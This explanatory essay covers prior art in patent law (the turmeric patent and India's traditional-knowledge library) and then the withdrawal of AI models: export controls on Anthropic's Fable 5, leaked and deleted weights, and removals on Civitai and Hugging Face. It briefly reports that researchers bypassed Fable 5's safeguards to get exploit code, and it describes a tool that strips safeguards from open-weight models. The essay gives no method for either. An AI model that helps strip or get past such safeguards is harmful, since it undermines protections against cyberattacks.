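Section 103 lets an examiner combine documents, which section 102 does not. Under a 1966 Supreme Court decision, the examiner determines what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it and the level of ordinary skill in the field, and considers objective evidence, such as an unexpectedly good result. In one case on Prosecution Insights, a website that reproduces patent office correspondence, an applicant claimed a treatment for Parkinson's disease with a mixture of curcuminoids, the group of turmeric compounds that includes curcumin. The examiner rejected sixteen claims as obvious by combining a study of curcumin in rats with an earlier patent.

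The power to combine documents mattered for the turmeric patent's narrower claims. The contents page of the *Journal of the Indian Medical Association* (1953) lists CSIR's main article as "The Effect of Certain Indigenous Remedies on the Healing of Wounds and Ulcers", and ulcers are the subject of claim 6. If the article described turmeric only on the skin, it could not anticipate claim 2, which requires the patient to swallow it. An examiner could still have rejected claim 2 as obvious by combining the article with another of CSIR's references that described taking turmeric by mouth.

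### What a publication cannot block

Prior art has no effect until somebody finds it and shows it to an examiner or a court. The 1953 article had been in libraries for more than forty years when the patent office granted the turmeric patent. According to MPR News, Mark Skoog, a partner in CSIR's law firm, found patenting turmeric rather absurd, but his colleagues still had to compile volumes of documents to get rid of the patent.

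A publication also blocks patents only on what it describes or makes obvious. Other patents on turmeric still existed in August 1997, when Business Standard concluded that there were none left, and the patent office has granted more since. Google's page for the cancelled patent lists 45 later patents and applications that cite it. The list is not entirely reliable, since it includes a vehicle part, a refrigerant and a method of controlling radio transmitters, but many of the entries concern turmeric or curcumin.

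Van Bich Nguyen obtained two of these patents, on turmeric for skin disorders (1999) and for "health ailments" (2000). Both go back to a filing on 30 June 1997, three months after the examiner first rejected Das and Cohly's claims. Suresh Patankar obtained one in 2014 on a herbal wound-healing composition. Emory University's 2004 patent is about using curcumin to inhibit blood vessel growth, whereas Das and Cohly had suggested that turmeric heals wounds partly by stimulating that growth.

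Only the claims decide what a patent restricts, so a title as broad as Nguyen's reveals little about it. These grants do not show that the office forgot the turmeric case. A book about using plain turmeric on wounds anticipates a claim to that use, but not a claim to a mixture of turmeric with other named herbs or to the use of purified curcumin against a different disease. The book may still help to show that those are obvious. An applicant who narrows a claim to avoid the old books also gets a narrower right, and everyone else can keep using what the books describe.

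Das and Cohly's patent is still prior art even though the patent office cancelled its claims in 1998, because the office had published the full text, including the doses and the two case histories, in March 1995. If someone had applied in 2000 to patent the use of half a gram of turmeric powder per square centimetre of wound, Das and Cohly's experiment on rats would have counted against the application.

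Challengers still use publications against turmeric patents in this way. A 2021 *Petition* against a later curcuminoid patent argued that a publication by Li anticipated claim 4 and, together with what a skilled person knew, made claims 5 and 6 obvious. It also argued that the patent was not entitled to the dates of two earlier applications. A later date lets a challenger use more prior art.

### The ayahuasca patent

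A document remains prior art permanently, but the patent office can revise its judgment of what the document shows. According to a USPTO notice, the Center for International Environmental Law requested re-examination of Loren Miller's plant patent on 30 March 1999. The patent covered "Da Vine", a variety of *Banisteriopsis caapi*, the vine from which Amazonian peoples make the ceremonial drink ayahuasca.

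By the usual account, the office rejected Miller's claim that November because dried specimens of the vine had been in public collections before he applied. It restored the patent in 2001 after Miller argued that his plant's leaves differed from the specimens'. Like CSIR, the Center had no right to reply to the patent owner's arguments.

The specimens' dates and public status did not change between 1999 and 2001. The office changed only its view of how closely they matched Miller's plant. A plant patent covers a single variety, so a small difference may be enough to save it. The difference between powder and paste did not save the turmeric patent.

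### Publishing to prevent a patent

Some companies publish descriptions of inventions they don't want to patent, to stop competitors from patenting them. Lawyers call this defensive publication. IBM issued a *Technical Disclosure Bulletin* for this purpose from 1958 to 1998. Until 2013 the US patent office also offered statutory invention registration, in which an applicant gave up the right to a patent and the office published the invention.

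The court decisions show that such a publication should carry a reliable date, be open to anyone, and be possible to find by subject, unlike the theses in the shoebox. It should also contain enough detail for a skilled reader to carry out the invention. The publisher does not have to prove that the invention works, so the publication can include untried variations, as long as a skilled reader could carry them out. Each variation makes it harder for a competitor to patent something slightly different.

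Publishing costs much less than patenting, but the publisher gets no right to stop anyone from copying the invention. Competitors learn how it works and may patent improvements that the description neither covers nor makes obvious. Defensive publication has no effect on patents with earlier dates, so a company can describe its product in full and still infringe one of them. If the company later wants a patent, it has a year from publication to apply in the United States, but in Europe the publication usually rules one out immediately.

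## Why did India build a library of published remedies and then restrict access to it?

To defeat the turmeric patent, CSIR had to find and translate books that were already public. India then set out to find and translate its other published remedies in advance, and to limit access to the resulting library almost entirely to patent examiners.

### Public but hard to find

Examiners can miss a document that passes the courts' accessibility test, because they have little time and may not read its language. *Ex-ante Information Provision and Innovation* (Choudhury and Khanna, 2015) cites research showing that American examiners spent an average of only 18 hours on each application. It also cites a study of US patents that listed non-patent documents, such as books and articles, as prior art. In 69% of these patents, the applicant had supplied every non-patent reference. An examiner was therefore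 unlikely to see an old book on herbal medicine unless the applicant mentioned it.

Indian medical texts were especially hard to find. According to CSIR's *Traditional Knowledge Digital Library Unit (TKDL)*, they are in languages such as Sanskrit, Arabic, Urdu and Tamil, some in dialects that nobody uses any more. Turmeric is *haridra* in Sanskrit, so an examiner who searched for "turmeric" or its botanical name, *Curcuma longa*, would have missed a Sanskrit text about it even if the whole text had been online.

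The government reacted quickly. In November 1997, Down To Earth's *Patenting a tradition* reported that the government planned an institute to catalogue the medicinal uses of plants described in old Indian literature. C.N.R. Rao, who headed CSIR's advisory board, called the turmeric case "an eye opener". A task force followed in 1999, and the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library in 2001.

### How the library works

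The library's staff take remedies from books on Ayurveda, Unani (a tradition with Greek and Arabic roots), Siddha (from the Tamil south) and Sowa Rigpa (Tibetan medicine). They also record yoga practices, and put every entry into a standard format in English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. All the books are public, and CSIR says anyone can obtain them.

The staff also sort the remedies with a classification like the one patent offices use. *Indian TKDL as a Model to Prevent Misappropriation* (Gupta, 2011) gives an example in which section A is Ayurveda, class A01 is pharmaceutical preparations, and subclass A01A is plant-based preparations, which are grouped further by plant part or physical form. Other subclasses sort the same preparations by disease or by how the patient takes them. The international patent classification used to have only a few subgroups for medicinal plants. CSIR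 credits its own system with expanding them to about 200, which helps examiners even if they don't use the library.

A database that only examiners can read, and that they must keep confidential, would probably not count as a printed publication, just as the reports in the restricted military library did not. But the entries do not need to be prior art, because the books they were taken from already are. India could therefore restrict access to the database without weakening the legal effect of the books.

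### The access agreements

Patent offices that sign an access agreement may use the library only to search for prior art and examine applications. Their examiners can query it but cannot pass on the whole collection, just as users of a closed AI model can query the model but cannot pass on its weights.

The European Patent Office (EPO) signed an access agreement in February 2009, and the US office signed one that November. Dominic Keating, who helped negotiate the American agreement, told Choudhury and Khanna that three of India's terms had caused trouble. One would have made the US office compensate CSIR for any lawsuits, and another limited access to five users. The hardest was a ban on showing any of the library's contents to the public, since American examiners must give applicants the documents behind a rejection. India eventually agreed that the office could give applicants printouts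 of the entries it cited and post its search results online, so any entry an American examiner cites can become public.

CSIR staff monitor newly published patent applications and send the relevant library entries to the patent office, so CSIR does not rely on examiners to search the library. Staff can do this even where no access agreement exists. According to Gupta, who ran the library, they had identified 14,234 applications in the patent class for medicinal plants by 2011.

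### A wound-healing application

The library's website, TKDL, reproduces part of an American examiner's report on an application by Manish Saxena of New Delhi to patent a herbal composition for burns and wounds. The examiner's main reference was a library entry on Jatyadi Tailam, a medicated oil for ulcers and lacerated wounds. Its ingredients include neem bark, jasmine leaf, liquorice root, turmeric, beeswax and copper sulphate in sesame oil.

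Jatyadi Tailam had most of the ingredients in Saxena's claims, but not coconut oil or the extracts of chilli, water lily and the fruit of *Terminalia chebula*. The examiner cited other documents for the missing ingredients. One was a library entry that describes water lily flowers in sesame oil, milk and clarified butter as a treatment for burns. Another was by a Nguyen, possibly the Van Bich Nguyen who patented turmeric for skin disorders.

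No single document contained the whole mixture, so the examiner rejected the claims as obvious under section 103. The extra ingredients were all well known for healing wounds when applied to the skin, and a skilled person would have expected a mixture of them to work even better. This was at least the second rejection on these grounds, and the examiner found the argument against it unpersuasive. Saxena amended his claims in June and July 2012. The application was still pending when TKDL published its account, so he may have ended up with a narrower patent or none at all.

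Indian examiners use the library too. In a case that TKDL also describes, CSIR opposed Gogaraju Ganga Raju's application for a composition containing curcumin, and cited nine books that recommend turmeric for conditions ranging from cancer to poor memory. The examiner found no inventive step and also relied on section 3(p) of India's Patents Act, which bars patents on inventions that are in effect traditional knowledge. American law has no such rule. Raju amended his claims in August 2013.

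### How many patents has it stopped?

The library held 515,788 entries in March 2025, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Traditional Knowledge Digital Library* (2025). Of these, 264,196 (just over half) came from Unani, 148,456 from Ayurveda and 88,403 from Siddha. Civil Services Chronicle's *Traditional Knowledge Digital Library (TKDL)* (2026) put the total at more than 520,000 in February 2026.

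The ministry also reported that 375 patent applications had been refused, amended, withdrawn or abandoned because of evidence from the library. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines different outcomes. A refusal ends an application, but an applicant who amends a claim may still get a useful patent. Applicants also abandon applications for commercial reasons, and CSIR cannot always know whether the library's evidence was the reason.

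CSIR emphasises how cheap and fast the library is. It notes that an Indian export agency spent about 70 million rupees on legal fees to get a few claims of a basmati rice patent revoked. But CSIR's own turmeric challenge cost less than a hundredth of that, and the comparison leaves out the cost of building the library. Gupta contrasted European applications that ended within weeks of a submission from CSIR with oppositions to granted patents that took ten years or more. He did not include the turmeric case, which was much quicker. Still, stopping a bad patent before it is granted is much better, because no one has to live with the patent while it is being challenged.

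Gupta also claimed that the library deterred people from applying for patents at all. He reported that European applications on medicinal plants relevant to Indian medicine fell by 44% after the EPO signed, from 25 in one four-month period to 14 in the same months a year later. Numbers this small fluctuate a lot, and his table shows a similar drop, from 55 to 30, between February–September 2006 and the same months of 2007, two years before the agreement.

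Choudhury and Khanna provide a better test. They collected 11,262 herbal patents filed in Europe and the United States between 1977 and 2013. European examiners got the Indian material about four years before American ones, so if it mattered, herbal patenting should have changed in Europe first. They found that the trend in filings broke in 2005 in Europe and in 2010 in the United States. Compared with American filings, European filings also shifted after 2006 from purely herbal mixtures towards herbs combined with synthetic compounds, which the old books are less likely to describe. Search records showed that American examiners looked for herbal prior art more often after 2009, especially when the application involved Indian herbs.

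The search records are the most convincing evidence, because they show that examiners changed their behaviour when the library arrived. The changes in filings could have other causes, since anything else that affected European herbal patents around 2005 could have had a similar effect. European examiners also had only an interim database in 2005, not the full library. It held about 27,000 remedies, drawn mostly from two journals that a CSIR institute published. The European results are therefore evidence that making prior art easy to find helps, but they do not show that keeping the database confidential does.

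### The dilemma

The old texts had been hard for both companies and patent examiners to use. A searchable catalogue in English, with botanical names and a list of remedies for each disease, would help anyone looking for a new product. Prior art stops a company from patenting an old remedy but not from selling it. It also gives the people who preserved the remedy no right to be asked for permission or paid, and they cannot patent it themselves.

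Restricting the library makes copying more expensive, but it does not make the knowledge secret, because a drug company can still buy the books and hire translators. India withholds its own work of translating and sorting, which it paid for and could reasonably want to charge for. The restriction also hurts honest applicants, who cannot search the library before they file. Some would have dropped or narrowed their applications if they had known what was in it. Many of these applicants are Indian, as Saxena's case shows.

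India has tried to solve the problem of payment separately. Under a 2023 amendment to its biodiversity law, people must notify the National Biodiversity Authority or get its approval before they seek intellectual property rights based on Indian biological material and the knowledge that goes with it. This gives the authority a chance to set terms, but foreign patent offices do not have to enforce Indian law.

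The dilemma is worse for remedies that nobody has published. In 2022 a note from PIB, the Indian government's press office, mentioned plans to consider adding material from People's Biodiversity Registers, which record what local communities know about their plants and animals. The library's entries from old books only translate what is already public, but an entry for an unpublished remedy might not count against later patents if it is closed, and would let anyone use the remedy if it is open.

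Critics of such databases worry mainly about these communities. At an event that WHO (2026) described in September, James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International said communities' rights in a database are hard to protect once the material crosses borders. He proposed linking separate databases instead of pooling their contents, and setting payment terms case by case. Margo Bagley, a law professor at Emory University, said AI could speed up the discovery of drugs from traditional remedies but make it harder to trace who contributed the knowledge.

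### The 2022 decision to open the library

India's cabinet approved wider access to the library on 17 August 2022. According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves widening access of the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library (TKDL) database*, the government wanted the library to encourage research and new businesses as well as block patents. Access would open in phases to Indian and foreign users, who would pay a subscription. The intended subscribers included drug and cosmetics companies, universities, practitioners of traditional medicine and "knowledge holders". The practitioners and knowledge holders would therefore pay to consult a record of their own traditions, and the announcement did not promise them a share of the income.

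There is little sign that this has happened. At the time of the decision, 14 patent offices had access to the full library. CSIR now lists 17 and still describes access only for patent offices. Brazil's office joined under an arrangement of 21 February 2026.

### The 2024 treaty

An international treaty instead requires patent applicants to disclose where their material and knowledge came from. Member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge on 24 May 2024. If an invention depends on the specific properties of a plant or other genetic resource, the applicant must name its country of origin. If it depends on traditional knowledge about such a resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided the knowledge.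 Applicants who do not know may instead name their source, which can be a scientific article, or declare that they do not know the source either. Patent offices have no duty to check the answers.

The duty would have made little difference to the turmeric patent, because Das and Cohly had already acknowledged the Indian tradition. If they did not know where the turmeric grew, they could have named the company that supplied their powder. The only grounds for rejecting the claims would still have been lack of novelty or obviousness.

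The treaty also limits the penalties. Countries must normally let an applicant correct an omission before they impose a sanction. They may not revoke a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose, but they may impose sanctions after grant, including revocation, if the applicant intended to deceive. Infojustice, a site on intellectual property law, criticised an earlier draft of this limit because it would have required nearly every developing country with a law on genetic resources to weaken that law, but the final text kept the limit. It protects the owner of a real invention from losing the patent over a paperwork mistake. However, an applicant who leaves out the source risks little unless someone can prove fraud.

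The treaty encourages databases like India's and lets the country that runs one control access. CSIR regards these provisions as recognition of its work. But India is not among the signatories WIPO (2026) listed in March, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* shows no later accession by India.

The treaty will take effect three months after fifteen states or eligible organisations have ratified or acceded to it. Malawi, Uganda and Albania were the first three, and WIPO recorded Peru as the fourth on 8 July 2026. Chidi Oguamanam, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote in ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) that the United States strongly opposed the treaty and that other industrialised countries had shown little interest. Liberia may be next to join. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reported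 on 26 November that the Senate had joined the House of Representatives in approving ratification, but the country will count towards the fifteen only when it deposits the ratification document with WIPO.

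## What happens when someone tries to withdraw an AI model?

CSIR decides who may search its library of remedies, and it could presumably shut out a patent office that broke its agreement. The developer of a closed AI model has similar control over who can use the model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, a leading American developer, exercise that control.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, a letter arrived from the Commerce Department and took effect immediately.

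The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees in the United States. In Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that term includes everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time which users were foreign persons, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was switching both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

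Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

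Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. It gave the same exploit task to other models, and every one it tested succeeded, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, the capability in Amazon's report was still available from other models after the order.

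Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations, and to their foreign staff and its own, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost nineteen days.

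Anthropic had stopped offering the model but kept its weights. In the meantime, it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Every user of Fable 5 got this fix, whether they wanted it or not. The publisher of an open-weight model could not have imposed it on every user.

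### GLM-5.2 arrives

On 13 June, the day after the order, China's Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the company published the weights on 16 June. The weights take up 1.51 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in under three and a half hours.

The timing was presumably a coincidence, since the release would have taken more than four days to prepare and the order came without warning. The order named two models from one American company, so it did not affect GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described the excitement over the new model while officials were still arguing about how to let the American ones back. A security researcher told Axios he worried that restricting American models would leave defenders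 less able to anticipate what was coming. The exception for Mythos 5 went to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that some officials had a similar worry.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The tests did not use Z.ai's service, so once CAISI had the weights, Z.ai could not have interrupted the tests by closing that service or deleting the download page.

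### What a closed model leaves behind

Even a complete withdrawal of a closed model does not undo what people have already done with it. If Fable 5 found a software flaw for someone on 11 June, that person still knew about the flaw on 13 June. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for thirty days, which would have let it check for signs of misuse, but it could not remove the model's answers from customers' files.

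Those answers can also train another model. In distillation, as Harvard Law Review describes it, people send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the replies. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have used distillation to copy capabilities from its models. Distillation does not require the original model's weights, and switching off the original does not affect a model already trained on its answers.

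In March 2023, a Stanford group trained its Alpaca model on 52,000 exchanges generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600 in total. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but anyone could still train on the exchanges. Alpaca learned to follow instructions as text-davinci-003 did, but gained much less of its knowledge, because 52,000 short answers contain only a little of what a large model can do. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for little more than three days before switching it off, which limited how much anyone could have collected, although a well-funded laboratory can ask a great many questions in that time.

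Competitors also learn that the capability is possible. A company will be more willing to spend a hundred million dollars training a model for some skill if it has seen another model use that skill. This effect is hard to measure because competitors usually have several other reasons to believe the skill is possible.

Companies routinely shut down closed models permanently, mostly because old models cost money to keep running. To measure the effect on research, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. They found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About a third of those, 7,067, relied on at least one model that the company had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used was gone, so nobody could rerun that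 part of the experiments through an official interface.

Other researchers can still cite those papers but cannot repeat the work. Dong and colleagues found it hard even to tell which models the papers had used, since only 14% of the mentions gave an exact version. An experiment on an open-weight model stays repeatable for as long as someone keeps the file, so anyone who wants reproducible science has a reason to like weights that cannot be withdrawn.

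### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

A closed or restricted model can become open-weight without its developer intending it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files as a torrent, which lets people copy files directly from one another's computers. Meta kept vetting applicants and sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the files or tools for fetching them. Removing a web page does not stop a torrent as long as anyone is still sharing the files.

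Meta could not have undone all the effects of the leak by recovering the original files. Within weeks programmers had LLaMA running on laptops, and other groups had built new models on it. To respect Meta's licence, the makers of one of these, Vicuna, at first published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to a copy of LLaMA, which by then was easy to find. Vicuna is still one of the two most common model families at its main size, 13 billion parameters, in the papers that Dong and colleagues counted. The other is LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which Meta let almost anyone download from July 2023. After that there was little point in pursuing copies of the older, weaker model.

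A group of Microsoft researchers intentionally released the weights of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 but took them down about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten the toxicity tests the company required before a release. The licence allowed anyone to redistribute the files, and users quickly put copies back online. The researchers promised to restore the official version after testing, but apparently never did. They had not found anything dangerous in the model, but if they had found a serious problem in later tests, taking the weights down after a day would have been too late to stop copies from spreading.

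The company Runway put Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, asked the site to remove it but soon dropped the request. Runway deleted this main copy in August 2024, almost two years after posting it, without giving a reason.

Download figures suggest that most people hardly noticed when Runway deleted its model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models added to the site in the last twelve months of that period, DeepSeek-R1, probably the most talked-about model of the year, ranks first with 2.8% of the downloads. A repository with the same name as the deleted Runway model ranks second with 2.4%, and another with "archive" added to the name has 1.1%.

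Judging by their names, both are very likely copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. If so, in the year after its publisher removed it, this 2022 model had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1. The ranking was supposed to exclude old models because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically, but the site records a re-uploaded copy as new, so the filter would miss it. Some of the downloads therefore probably came from programs whose developers had merely replaced the old address with the new one. Counting at most one download per user, per model, per day reduces this problem but does not remove it.

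### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people. People used many of them to make sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also cites new regulations. Most of these models are adapters, small files that adjust a large image generator to draw a particular person. They are much easier to store and move than a complete model.

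*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 221,304 files on Civitai, found 33,804 that the site's labels marked as copying a real person. The researchers later gave 404 Media a list of deleted models, which showed that Civitai had removed at least 50,000. By July 2025, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Civitai had made this easier by telling uploaders that they had "a short period of time" before the files would be removed. Users who had already begun to organise an archive sped up. They shared software that moved files in batches, gave the copies dull names such as "Test model", and built a separate index. Advance notice is fair to honest users, but it also gives everyone else a deadline for copying. If Civitai had deleted the files first and explained later, users would probably have saved fewer models, though they would still have had the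 files they downloaded before May.

Hugging Face, which hosted the copies, acted slowly. The news site Transformer sent the company a list of the models it had found. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the accounts responsible for most of the uploads.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without help from journalists. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. Renaming a file does not change its hash, so a host with a list of hashes can detect exact copies automatically. An uploader can evade the check by altering the file slightly, which changes the hash. But this would have taken the archivists some effort, and the users who gave their uploads names like "Test model" apparently did not expect a thorough search.

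### Removing one model and leaving its neighbours

Hugging Face had no content policy when it made its first well-known decision about withdrawing a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model in 2022 on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for hate speech. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and then put it on Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the tool for trying it in a browser. The staff eventually blocked access completely.

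One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the objection has some merit, because researchers could also have used Kilcher's model to study or detect hate speech. Even after the removal, and even if nobody had kept a copy, somebody else could have made another version, because the public language model and published collection of posts that Kilcher had started from were still available.

Hugging Face's policy now forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how the company applied this policy to open-weight models whose safeguards someone had removed. In July more than 6,500 models on the site were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October Hugging Face took down one whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. In November Stokel-Walker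 found that the same uploader still had another version of the same underlying model on the site, under a name that didn't mention attacks.

This distinction could be sensible, since a security researcher may have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. But if the decision depends on the name, an uploader can comply by choosing a blander one. The company did not apply even that test consistently. Several other models stayed up although their descriptions openly mentioned attacks, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why.

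Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, said that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering everybody models with the safeguards already removed was a further step. Both can be right, because taking down an altered model leaves the original weights and the published method for altering them. People with some skill can remake the model in an afternoon, while others lose access unless they find another copy.

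### Why deletion fails

If a thousand people each hold a copy of a model, and each copy independently has a 99% chance of being deleted, the chance that every copy is deleted is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. The table gives the chance that no copy survives for other numbers of copies and other chances of deletion.

| Copies | 90% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
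|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 23,000 | 37% |

An even chance of removing all thousand copies would require each deletion to succeed about 99.93% of the time. No one has come close to that rate with a popular file. A thousand copies is also small compared with the 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 in its first month, even if automated systems made most of them.

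The calculation is too optimistic because it treats the number of copies as fixed. People can copy the files that remain, so ten copies may become a thousand again within a week. A deletion campaign has to find copies faster than people make them, and people who hear about the campaign learn which file to save. A search for the original file will also miss altered and compressed versions.

Deleting every copy of a model is hard even when the people who hold the copies would want to get rid of them. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried a Windows virus, according to the short news report *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Users had downloaded them 2,428 times before the site disabled them. Disabling them did not remove the files from users' computers, and some of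 those users have presumably never heard about the virus. One copy was also still available from another service when Faisal wrote.

### When a model can vanish

The assumption of independence matters more than the exact success rate. If all thousand copies are on one company's servers, and there is a 99% chance that the company obeys a request to delete them, the chance that none survives is also 99%, because one decision applies to every copy. If instead 990 holders are certain to delete their copies and ten are certain to refuse, the average success rate is still 99%, but the chance that none survives is zero.

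A popular model is probably closest to the case with ten refusers. The people least likely to delete a forbidden model may include those the deletion is aimed at. If one of them keeps an offline copy, the model survives even if everyone else deletes theirs.

Most models, however, are not popular. Hugging Face listed 1.88 million models in August 2025, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that only 851,000 of them had ever reached 200 downloads. The others, more than a million, together accounted for 2.4% of downloads. Someone who tried one of these once has little reason to keep several gigabytes on a disk. For many of them, the only remaining copies may be the maker's own and the one on Hugging Face, and deleting both would then erase the model.

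Some models do seem to disappear. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that three models in a sample chosen for manual examination could not be opened, possibly because their owners had deleted or renamed them. This is only weak evidence, since a renamed model still exists and a deleted one may survive elsewhere. A proper estimate would need regular snapshots of everything on Hugging Face, followed by a search for each missing file on other sites. Even that would miss private copies, so it would give only an upper limit on how many models had vanished entirely.

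Because so many models depend on one site, a single decision or failure there could remove many of them at once. This would make it harder to preserve the history of the field. It would only slightly reassure people worried about dangerous models, because a model that few people download is unlikely to be the most capable one, and its users are unlikely to depend on it. Removing an obscure model could matter more if its maker had trained it for something unusual, such as a specialised task in biology, and the host acted before many people noticed it.

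### What removal does to casual use

A host can still make a model much less convenient to use. A model's page on Hugging Face has the files, instructions and sometimes a way to try the model in a browser, and removing the page takes all of these away. For a person without a suitable graphics card, losing the browser version may matter more than losing the files. Delangue first proposed leaving the files for Kilcher's model up but making them harder to use for people with little technical knowledge.

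Civitai's deletions give a rough measure of how much a removal can achieve. Two months later, the collection that 404 Media found held about 5,000 re-uploaded models out of at least 50,000, so roughly nine in ten were missing from it. Most of those may still exist on private disks, and the archivists were still working. But a casual user cannot download a file from a stranger's disk, and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have revealed the disguised copies either. The models that returned were probably the ones people wanted most, so use of the banned models must have fallen by much less than nine tenths.

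Better data exists on what users do when a whole site closes, although it covers images, not model files. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked activity on three other forums over 48 weeks. They used each forum's sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate its deepfake activity had the two events not happened.

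Activity rose above the prediction on all three forums and stayed there for a long time. On one of them the rise had begun before either event, so something else must have contributed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved rather than shrank. Their data is better evidence that it moved than that it didn't shrink, because they measured only the forums that stayed open. If half of MrDeepfakes' users had moved and the other half had quit, the three forums would still have grown.

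The users who moved already had other large forums to use. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in an earlier count, while the deepfake and celebrity sections of two of the other forums had 104,418 and 359,400. Closing a site or removing a model probably reduces casual use most when people can't easily find a good substitute. People who wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 after August 2024 could find an exact copy under nearly the same name on the same site.

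## Does a released model lose its danger as newer models overtake it?

Nobody can recall every copy of a popular model, but newer models soon outperform it. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it was probably the best open-weight model in the world. Less than three months later, the company published a better one, GLM-5.3. Perhaps old weights become harmless with time, so nobody needs to withdraw them.

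GLM-5.3 lowered GLM-5.2's rank but did not change the older model's weights, so that model can still do in December whatever it could do in June. If it could help someone break into a hospital's network then, it still can, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

Criminals choosing a model do care about its rank. Most would presumably prefer GLM-5.3, so deleting every copy of GLM-5.2 now would prevent few crimes. The hospital is no safer just because a newer model has overtaken GLM-5.2, since criminals can get the better one for the same price. Some people also stay with an old model because it fits their hardware or their software depends on it, as the downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest.

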